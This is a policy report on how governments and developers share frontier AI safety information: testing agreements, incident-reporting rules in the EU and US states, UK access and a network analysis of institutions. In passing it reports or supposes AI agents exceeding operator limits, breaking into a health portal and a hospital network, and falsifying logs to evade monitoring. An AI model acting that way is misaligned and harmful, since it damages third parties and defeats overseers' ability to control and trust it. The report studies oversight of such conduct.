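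The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This leaves out many of the strongest Chinese models. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them, because it depends on developers' cooperation. The government can still test an open model after release without the developer's help. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released openly in June 2026. But testing after release is too late to give defenders a head start, and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

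By late August the NSA wanted access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part in the testing, so the companies' agreement at the White House does not show how many of them had submitted a model.

### From one centre to several agencies

In late November 2026, NIST still described the centre, now called CAISSI, as industry's primary point of contact for testing, but several other bodies were already helping to collect or use safety information.

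| Body | Its part in the process |
|---|---|
| CAISSI (Commerce) | Signs testing agreements, leads unclassified evaluations and convenes the TRAINS Taskforce |
| NSA (War Department) | Decides which models are covered and receives voluntary incident reports |
| CISA (Homeland Security) | Helps design the benchmark and framework, and receives cyber incident reports that the law requires |
| Treasury | Helps design the benchmark and framework, and has the task of forming the clearinghouse |
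| Justice Department | Coordinates law enforcement involving AI |
| Super Intelligence Force | Advises the president and plans a new reporting system for developers |

Before the order, Tom's Hardware noted that it was unclear how the centre's voluntary agreements would fit with a new review process. The order never mentions the centre or its agreements, so it does not resolve this. A developer might give the same model to CAISI for tests on biological weapons and to the NSA for tests on hacking. The two agencies could share one copy and one set of security rules, or each negotiate their own.

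The NSA is a sensible choice for judging cyber capabilities because it breaks into foreign networks and defends American ones. Its staff are better placed than most civilian testers to judge whether a model would help a skilled attacker. But the NSA belongs to the department that labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk five months before the framework was finished, though Anthropic still attended the August meeting.

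Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told Fortune that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill she co-sponsors, would put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership. Congress could follow her advice and still have the NSA run the cyber tests if a civilian agency commissioned them and received the results.

CAISI's staff may also be less independent than before, since two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press in November that they had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

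### Incident reports and the Super Intelligence Force

Testing before release can miss events during a model's training or while a company uses it internally. On 16 October 2026, CAISSI, CISA and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and evaluation. The practices focus on "SI control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions without instruction and breaks the limits its operator set. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies asked developers to share information about such incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA. The guidance also reminds companies to meet any legal duty to report to CISA after a serious incident.

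The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, may produce a different system. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes it as a task force to coordinate the government's AI strategy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, defense undersecretary Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office.

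*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. Michael's job is to build a reporting system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The Force also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models.

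That week the Force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but they had no new rule to enforce. According to a White House account, the meeting did not discuss any. The charter raises the possibility of a law requiring developers to tell the government about breaches, hacks and attempts to get around safeguards. It also suggests automated alerts. These details come from a copy of the charter that the Wall Street Journal and Politico obtained, according to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*. The White House had not released official details of the Force's powers.

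Automated alerts could reach the government before a company's lawyers and executives had decided what to disclose. Somebody would still have to define what triggers an alert. If the company did this alone, it could set the threshold too high, but a very low threshold would send officials more reports than they could review, since users try to get around safeguards all the time.

Kupor has suggested independent auditors as another source of information. In a television interview on 12 October, he said that they could report to companies' boards while officials could still check compliance, according to a summary in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The government would then depend less on developers' own accounts.

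A company may hesitate to report a failure to people who could punish it. Ferguson's agency enforces competition and consumer law. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to organize criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists the task force's duties, which include serving as the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force. It is unclear from these announcements whether voluntary reports will go to prosecutors. The government could promise not to use voluntary reports as evidence, which would encourage companies to come forward. But a company that had been reckless could then protect itself by reporting first, so the promise would need an exception for serious misconduct.

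The Force's 120 days end on 12 February 2027, so in early December 2026 it had about ten weeks left to recommend whether companies should be legally required to report.

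## What do governments outside the United States receive?

Britain receives unreleased models from American developers, but only while the companies and the US government allow it. Many of Britain's allies mainly get testing methods and research findings through a network of government institutes. The European Union can also demand some reports by law. China and the United States have promised to warn each other about serious AI incidents.

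### How Britain gets models before release

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) depends on voluntary agreements with developers. *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, lists agreements with OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All four also have agreements with the American testing centre. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, according to AISI's website.

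The institute's work on GPT-5 is the clearest example of what this access can achieve. Before OpenAI released the model in 2025, British testers found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that would have let users get help with biological weapons. According to CEPA, all of them were fixed before release. This is better evidence than a count of evaluations because it links the testing to specific fixes.

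Anthropic and OpenAI also worked with the British and American institutes on the companies' safeguards that year. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that UK AISI said the companies provided "deep system access". Testers should find a safeguard's weak points faster if they can see how it works than if they can only type in prompts and watch for refusals.

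The British government doesn't publish a full list of the models it tests. In January 2026 a member of parliament pointed out that Google DeepMind had provided Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). But ministers do share good news about access. In June one of them told the House of Lords that UK AISI had been among "only a handful of organisations" with early access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models (transcript in Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

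UK AISI publishes some of what it learns. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reports that testers could jailbreak every model, although doing so took about 40 times longer than it once had. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the length of some cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026, the institute was reporting faster doubling.

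Any government can read these findings. A health ministry in Nairobi or Ottawa can use them to understand how fast the risks are growing, but it can't tell from a trend across 30 models what is wrong with the one its hospitals are about to buy. UK AISI sometimes writes about individual models too. For example, it published a post on "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, but only after Anthropic had released the model.

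### The American request of September 2026

The US government had shown in June that it could cut off foreign users of American models. Three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, a US directive suspended foreign access to that model and Mythos 5. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, attributes the directive to national security concerns and a disagreement over a possible jailbreak. A member of the House of Lords said Anthropic had less than 90 minutes to comply.

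The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to UK AISI for testing before release until the US government had tested them, Politico reported on 24 September. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's summary of the Politico report, *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

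Anthropic had already withheld one model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from UK AISI, as the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee earlier in September. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. The company may have been following the White House's request, but the press reports don't establish that.

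OpenAI declined to comment on the request. De Zoete's letter said that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The reports do not name any model that OpenAI held back.

If the United States tested a model first, Britain might still be able to test it before release. If American testers took two weeks and the company waited another month before release, UK AISI would have time to find problems. But if the company gave the US government the full 30 days that the June executive order allows and released the model soon afterwards, British testers might have only a few days.

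The White House's security argument is reasonable, since a model skilled at finding software flaws could find them in American government systems, and every extra copy is another chance for a leak. But Britain uses much of the same software and also needs time to fix it. Delaying UK AISI's access would also leave less time for a second check by a body with far more money than its American counterpart.

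The Trump administration dropped the request within three weeks. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give UK AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan, who had lobbied for the change, confirmed it in a speech the next day. He partly credited a recent summit with King Charles that brought together ministers and technology executives, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

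Narayan named only one of the models then under evaluation, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Politico's report had been about OpenAI and Anthropic, so the evaluation of Argon doesn't show that either company had resumed sharing. Narayan said that a country that relies on "someone else's technology" has to be realistic about whether any arrangement will last. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also reported these remarks.

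### The network of institutes

Most governments have no arrangement like Britain's. Some work together through a network launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name describes a more technical purpose and omits "safety", a word the British and American institutes had dropped from their own names earlier that year.

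At their first meeting, the members promised to share research findings, results from their own evaluations, ways of interpreting tests, and technical tools. They would do this "as appropriate", so each institute decides what to share. Members also run joint tests, and some have separate agreements with each other. In May 2026, UK AISI and its Australian counterpart agreed to work together on evaluation methods and share research findings, according to a post listed on UK AISI's website.

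Common testing methods can help companies as well as governments. If Japan and Canada test for the same danger in completely different ways, a developer may have to pass both sets of tests. A shared standard would save developers work and make it harder for them to move to whichever country requires the least.

### What should Britain and the United States share with the network?

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes that the institutes sort information by whether it includes anything that belongs to a company and whether a leak could help someone build a more capable model or threaten national security. If neither is true, they would share the information by default. If either is true, they would keep it from the network for now, though they might give it to a trusted ally. They would decide unclear cases one at a time.

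| Tier | Example | Reason to share | Reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| By default | A definition of an "AI incident" | Countries could later build a common reporting system | Very little, since it contains no secrets |
| Case by case | Full instructions for testing a dangerous capability | More institutes could run the test | An attacker could use the same techniques to bring out the capability |
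| Only with high trust | Test results for an unreleased model | Other governments could prepare for it | A leak could help competitors, and the developer might stop cooperating |

Thurnherr puts results from pre-deployment testing in the high-trust tier until the model is released and in the case-by-case tier afterwards. This protects the developer when a leak would harm it most, but it also means most governments would learn about a dangerous capability only once people in their countries could already use it.

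A less detailed warning might avoid some of this problem. If UK AISI found that an unreleased model could break into a common type of hospital software, it could tell the other institutes to expect a more capable hacking tool within a month, without naming the developer or describing the test. Thurnherr suggests something similar for cyber incidents at AI companies, where detailed reports could expose weaknesses that thieves might use to steal a model, but less detailed ones might be safe to share.

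Keeping companies' trust is a weaker reason for secrecy than preventing leaks, because it applies only while testing is voluntary. A developer legally required to provide its model could not withdraw access in response to sharing it opposed. Thurnherr recognizes this and expects the framework to need frequent revision as the institutes' powers change.

Sharing also carries a risk, because if every institute adopts British methods, they may all miss the same flaw. Thurnherr therefore thinks some duplication is useful, and the network should not be judged only by how much work it saves.

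### The US–China incident channel

China is not among the network's founding members, and its exchanges with the United States are less technical. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. He kept chip export restrictions out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

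The United States and China announced an agreement within a week, after President Xi Jinping visited the White House. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' nearly identical versions. The White House described a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", while China's State Council wrote "AI incidents". The two governments also set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The sentences they published on the channel do not define an incident, name the officials who would run it or set a deadline for a warning.

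Such a channel could prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American company's AI agent escaped a test and broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might take this for an attack by US intelligence unless Washington could quickly explain what had happened. But Washington would first have to know about it. The Super Intelligence Force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models, according to The Straits Times, but it had no new rule to enforce this.

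On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would be closer to what the institutes' network does, and would not require either country to give the other a model or its test results.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported that Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. By early December there was no public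 sign that either government had used the incident channel.

The rivalry limits what each side will say. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. After the meeting, Bessent described American companies' technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

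A change of government could also end the new channel unless permanent staff on both sides run it. American and Chinese officials held a first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not continue after the US administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

### What can a country without a frontier developer offer?

China has its own AI developers, so it can offer the United States warnings about their models in return, but most countries can't. Even Britain's position is ambiguous. Thurnherr counts it among the countries with frontier companies, presumably because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, but an American company owns Google DeepMind. If talks with a developer broke down, Britain would lose its early view of the model, while the developer would lose only some useful testing.

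Building a domestic rival would be slow and expensive. The British government says it is investing £1.6 billion in the country's own AI capabilities, including £500 million directly in British AI companies. Frontier models cost so much to train that that sum would not keep a British developer at the frontier for long.

Good testing is the most obvious thing a government can offer instead. A developer has a reason to send its model to a government that will find serious flaws before customers do. Smaller institutes could specialize. Kenya's, for example, could check whether a model's safeguards work as well in Swahili as in English, which a tester in California might struggle to do.

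Governments also have evidence from their own computer systems. In September, Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A system's records can show what an agent did there, which the developer may not know. A government could agree to share such records quickly in return for early warnings about similar agents.

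A country with a large market could also set conditions for selling models there. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, has called for a regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). Britain would then rely less on developers' goodwill. But a developer might respond by releasing its model in Britain later or not at all, and the US government could still forbid it to hand over the model. A company would find it harder to ignore the same demand from several countries.

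## What must developers report by law?

Developers of the largest AI models must report serious incidents to the European Union and to California. New York and Illinois will add similar duties on 1 January 2027. All of these laws apply to only a few companies. The state laws also cover only a few kinds of incident, so a developer's AI agent could break into a stranger's computers without any of the three states requiring a report.

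The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest duties are for models with "systemic risk", which roughly means they are capable enough to cause large-scale harm. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how a company can meet these duties. Companies that don't sign the Code must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Meta declined to sign when the Code came out.

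California was the first state to act, with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

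Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the state House passed 110 to 0. The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Its maximum fines match New York's, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

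| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force on 4 December 2026? | Yes | Yes | No, starts 1 January 2027 | No, starts 1 January 2027 |
| Who must report | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ training operations | Same as California | Same as California |
| What triggers a report | A "serious incident", such as a death or serious damage to property | A "critical safety incident", a narrower category | Same as California | Same as California |
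| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same as New York |
| Who receives it | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
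| Who else may read it | Other authorities bound by confidentiality | The legislature, governor, federal government and state agencies, if officials forward it | Other government bodies, if officials forward it | Same as California |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only | Same as New York |

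The EU's fines are far larger than the states'. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could owe the EU $600 million, while California could fine it no more than $1 million per violation.

### What counts as an incident

The three state laws define a critical safety incident in almost the same words. It can be any of four things:

- Someone steals, changes or gets unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
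- A "catastrophic risk" turns into actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

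These definitions leave out some alarming events. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody got hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under these laws. The thieves might use the model to cause harm months later, when a warning would be much less useful. Only the fourth category covers a warning sign before anyone is harmed, and the developer is the first to judge whether the deception was serious enough to report.

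The EU's definition is broader. It includes serious harm to one person's health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. The Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, so a company that had signed it would have to report the theft within five days.

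California defines what developers must report so narrowly that its emergency office could receive no reports in a year. The Frontier Model Forum warns that broad definitions can overwhelm officials with reports, but California's law covers so few developers that the office could probably handle many more.

### One incident under three sets of rules

Suppose a large developer sells a model in Europe and the United States and also uses it internally to write code. On Wednesday 3 March 2027, at 9 a.m., its engineers find that an AI agent running on the model has falsified its activity logs to hide from the company's monitoring. The agent has also broken into the network of a hospital group with sites in Paris and New York. The group's booking system was down for a day, but nobody was hurt. The engineers already have good evidence of this, and the company accepts that the deception shows a materially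 greater catastrophic risk.

If the company uses all the time it is allowed, these offices learn about the incident in the following order:

| Latest time | Office that learns of the incident |
|---|---|
| Saturday 6 March, 9 a.m. | New York's office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Monday 8 March | The EU's AI Office, if the company has signed the Code and the break-in is a serious cybersecurity breach |
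| Thursday 18 March | California's Office of Emergency Services |

California and New York require developers to report only the incident's date, why it qualifies, a short plain description and whether it involved internal use of the model. Reports under the Code cover more, including the harm, what led to it and what the company is doing in response.

The Frontier Model Forum objects that short deadlines can force companies to report before they understand what went wrong. That would be a good argument against requiring a full investigation within 72 hours, but New York requires only a report, which doesn't have to give the cause and which the company can amend later.

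New York is also stricter about when the reporting period starts. Its 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15 days begin when the developer "discovers" the incident, so a company could argue that it had not discovered a critical safety incident until its lawyers decided that the event met the definition.

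Now suppose the agent broke into the hospital group without deceiving its developer. California and New York would no longer require a report, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The developer would still have to tell the AI Office if the break-in counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code.

If the agent had deceived its developer and also interfered with equipment keeping patients alive, both state laws would require disclosure within 24 hours. The company would have to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, but not necessarily the state's AI office. New York City police could therefore know about the incident two weeks before California's emergency office does.

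Neither state law requires the developer to tell the hospital group or other developers whose agents might do the same thing. Either state could pass the report to other government agencies, but neither has to.

### Reports without an incident

Large developers must also send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This is one of the few legal duties that cover unreleased models. The summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can choose another "reasonable" schedule by telling the state in writing. In New York, the office must agree to any different schedule.

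The duty requires little of a company that carries out few assessments, because it has little to summarize. The law partly deals with this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess internal use. California can fine a company that breaks its framework, but the company writes the framework itself and can choose to promise less in it.

From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they follow their frameworks and meet the law's publication duties. The auditor can see unredacted documents and can't have a financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit covers a different section of the law from the one on incident reporting, so it might not reveal that a developer had failed to report an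 incident.

In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the computing threshold. Companies that have signed the Code also give the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards. The Commission therefore has some information about a model before anything goes wrong.

The AI Act also lets the Commission demand further documents and information from a developer, and fine a company that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission issued binding information requests in August 2026, the month its enforcement powers took effect. SB 53 gives California's emergency office no comparable power. New York's office can write rules that require more information after an incident.

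The Commission could find out about internal models by asking a company to list every model above a certain size. But the AI Act's confidentiality rules protect the answers, so the public may never learn what the company disclosed.

### Why the laws cover so few companies

All three state laws apply to developers that have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train a model, including any later fine-tuning. Few organizations can afford this much computing. The EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk is a tenth as high, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would be above it but below the states' threshold.

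The state laws define a "large" frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Only large developers have to publish safety frameworks and send summaries about internal use. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws reach effectively every major frontier developer in the world, because they apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use.

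The revenue threshold creates a gap. A start-up could raise several billion dollars, train a model above the computing threshold, and use it only internally, selling nothing. It would have to report critical safety incidents, but California and New York couldn't fine it for failing to, because their penalties apply only to large developers. It also wouldn't have to send summaries about its internal use.

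The California Legislature said it limited the law because it wanted to warn policymakers and the public about risks from "the very most advanced" systems and to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The concern about smaller companies is reasonable, because a company with ten employees would struggle to write a safety framework and keep it up to date, while a company with thousands could assign a team to do it.

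The argument about relative risk is also fairly strong, because new dangerous capabilities are likely to appear first in the most capable models, which have usually needed the most computing power. If officials learn that a leading model can help design a pathogen, they have some time to prepare before smaller developers build models that can do the same.

But computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. A small company could train a specialized biology model with far less computing power than a general chatbot needs. It could also use distillation to copy some of a larger model's abilities with relatively little computing power. If someone then used either model to help make a weapon, the state laws would not require its developer to report this. California and Illinois only encourage developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

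California's lawmakers acknowledged in the law that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be needed. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. The EU's approach is more flexible because the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it falls below the computing threshold.

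A simple improvement would be to separate the duties by cost. Publishing and updating a safety framework is expensive, but filling in a four-part incident form is not. States could require only large developers to publish a framework, but require anyone whose model contributes to a mass-casualty event to report it.

### Who can read the reports

Journalists and the public cannot use public-records laws to get incident reports or summaries about internal use from any of the three states. California lawmakers explained that releasing these documents could threaten public safety or interfere with the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a working jailbreak, but a weaker reason to withhold the fact that a company had an incident two years ago and has since fixed the problem.

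The public gets annual summaries of what officials have reviewed. California's emergency office must produce its first by 1 January 2027, New York's office in 2028 and Illinois' agency in 2029. The reports go to each state's governor and legislature, and must combine and anonymize the incidents and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

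It is hard to keep companies anonymous when the law covers so few of them. If California reported one incident involving an AI agent, and one developer had been in the news for such an incident, readers would guess which company it was. Officials may therefore publish little more than the number of incidents reported. Even that would be useful, because it would show whether companies were reporting anything.

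New York will also publish a list of the large developers registered with its office. To register, a developer discloses its major owners and pays a share of the office's running costs. A company that fails to register can be fined $1,000 a day. Outsiders will be able to check the list for missing names, which they can't do in California.

### Protection for employees

An employee may be the only person who can tell the government that a company has failed to report something. California protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. The protection applies even if the employee is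 mistaken, as long as they had reasonable cause to believe what they reported.

A covered employee who sues must show that their disclosure more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for disclosures and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

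This protection doesn't cover telling a newspaper. It also leaves out most staff, such as a salesperson who sees a worrying email, though California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations.

Illinois also protects covered employees, and it amended its general whistleblower law to prohibit retaliation against people who in good faith report violations of the new act, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that New York's final law lacks the whistleblower protection included in earlier drafts. Employees there would have to rely on other laws. The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's existing whistleblower rules to people who report violations of the Act.

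New York thus has a faster deadline than California but weaker protection for the people most likely to notice a missed one.

### Has federal law displaced the state rules?

No federal statute had overridden the state reporting laws by early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists other methods the Trump administration had tried. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House published a plan for a national standard, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules.

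None of these repeals a state law. The task force could ask a court to block one, but it is still unsettled whether a court would agree, because Colorado rewrote its AI law before any court had ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department. Congress was considering bills that would limit state reporting rules, but on 2 December *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described states as still acting "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation".

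The state laws allow federal rules to substitute for their own. California's emergency office can accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its standards for incident reporting are at least roughly as strict. A developer could then report to the federal government instead, and California might receive no report. New York allows the same substitution but requires the developer to send its office a copy at the same time. Illinois accepts only federal rules that also require independent audits.

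California's law also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. If an agency's testing contract barred a company from telling anyone else about a dangerous result, the company might argue that it could not report a related incident to California. The law does not specify who decides whether such a conflict exists.

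## Which companies and institutions are central, and which are peripheral?

Leading American developers share safety information mainly through two hubs, the Frontier Model Forum and the US testing centre CAISI (now CAISSI). In May 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had formal ties to both, while Amazon, Meta and xAI each had a tie to one. Chinese developers had no announced tie to either. Among governments, Britain and Singapore have led the most joint tests, while Kenya and Canada have contributed work but, judging by the records, have not run the models themselves.

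### Counting ties and paths

The simplest measure of how central a participant is is degree, the number of ties it has. Another measure, betweenness, counts how often a participant lies on the shortest path between two others. A company with only two ties can have high betweenness if it is the only link between two groups.

For each pair of other participants, we find the fraction of the shortest paths between them that pass through Anthropic, counting all paths that tie for shortest. Anthropic's betweenness is the sum of these fractions. In general, the betweenness of a participant v is the sum, over all pairs of other participants s and t, of σ(s,t|v) / σ(s,t), where σ(s,t) is the number of shortest paths between s and t, and σ(s,t|v) is the number of those that pass through v.

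None of the studies discussed below maps the whole network, but published memberships are enough for a small example. As of May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum has ties to Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta, and CAISI has ties to Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Counting Google and Google DeepMind as one company gives nine participants, including the Forum and CAISI, and 11 ties.

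| Participant | Degree | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 16 |
| CAISI | 5 | 10 |
| Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI (each) | 2 | 1.5 |
| Amazon, Meta, xAI (each) | 1 | 0 |

The Forum's 16 comes from three groups of pairs:

- Nine pairs of Forum members include Amazon or Meta, and the shortest path between them always runs through the Forum. This gives 9 points.
- The other six pairs of members can connect through either the Forum or CAISI, so the Forum gets half a point for each, or 3 in total.
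- Amazon and Meta can reach CAISI and xAI only by going through the Forum first. These four pairs give 4 points.

CAISI gets the other 3 points from the six pairs that either hub can connect, and another 7 because xAI can reach the Forum and its six members only through CAISI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI connect the two sides of the network. Six pairs can be connected only through one of these four companies, and since any of the four works equally well, each gets a quarter of a point per pair.

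These scores are raw totals. The maximum is 28, the number of pairs among the other eight participants, so the Forum lies on 57% of the shortest paths between other participants and CAISI on 36%.

### How much the ranking depends on the map

These numbers look more exact than they are, because a few changes to the map would reorder them.

| Change to the map | Forum | CAISI | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI (each) |
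|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Meta signs an agreement with CAISI | 12 | 12 | 0.8 |
| Meta and Amazon both sign | 7.5 | 14.5 | 0.33 |
| Forum members deal with each other directly, without the Forum | None | 6 | 1 |
| UK AISI joins the map | 17 | 10 | 2.25 |
| Only the Forum passes information on | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Meta may well have signed an agreement with CAISI since May. In June the Trump administration was pressing it to do so, and the company said it hoped to sign "soon", according to Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise*. That agreement alone would give CAISI and the Forum equal scores. The article, following the New York Times, calls Meta the only major US developer without an agreement, although neither CAISI nor MeriTalk mentions one with Amazon. If Amazon had an unannounced agreement and Meta signed too, CAISI's score would be almost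 twice the Forum's.

Adding UK AISI shows how the two measures can differ. It has agreements with its American counterpart and with the four companies that deal with both hubs. Those five ties give it a betweenness of only 2, because every company it deals with already has other short routes to the rest. Betweenness measures who could pass information along, and is a poor guide to who is good at finding it. UK AISI's testers, for example, found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 before release.

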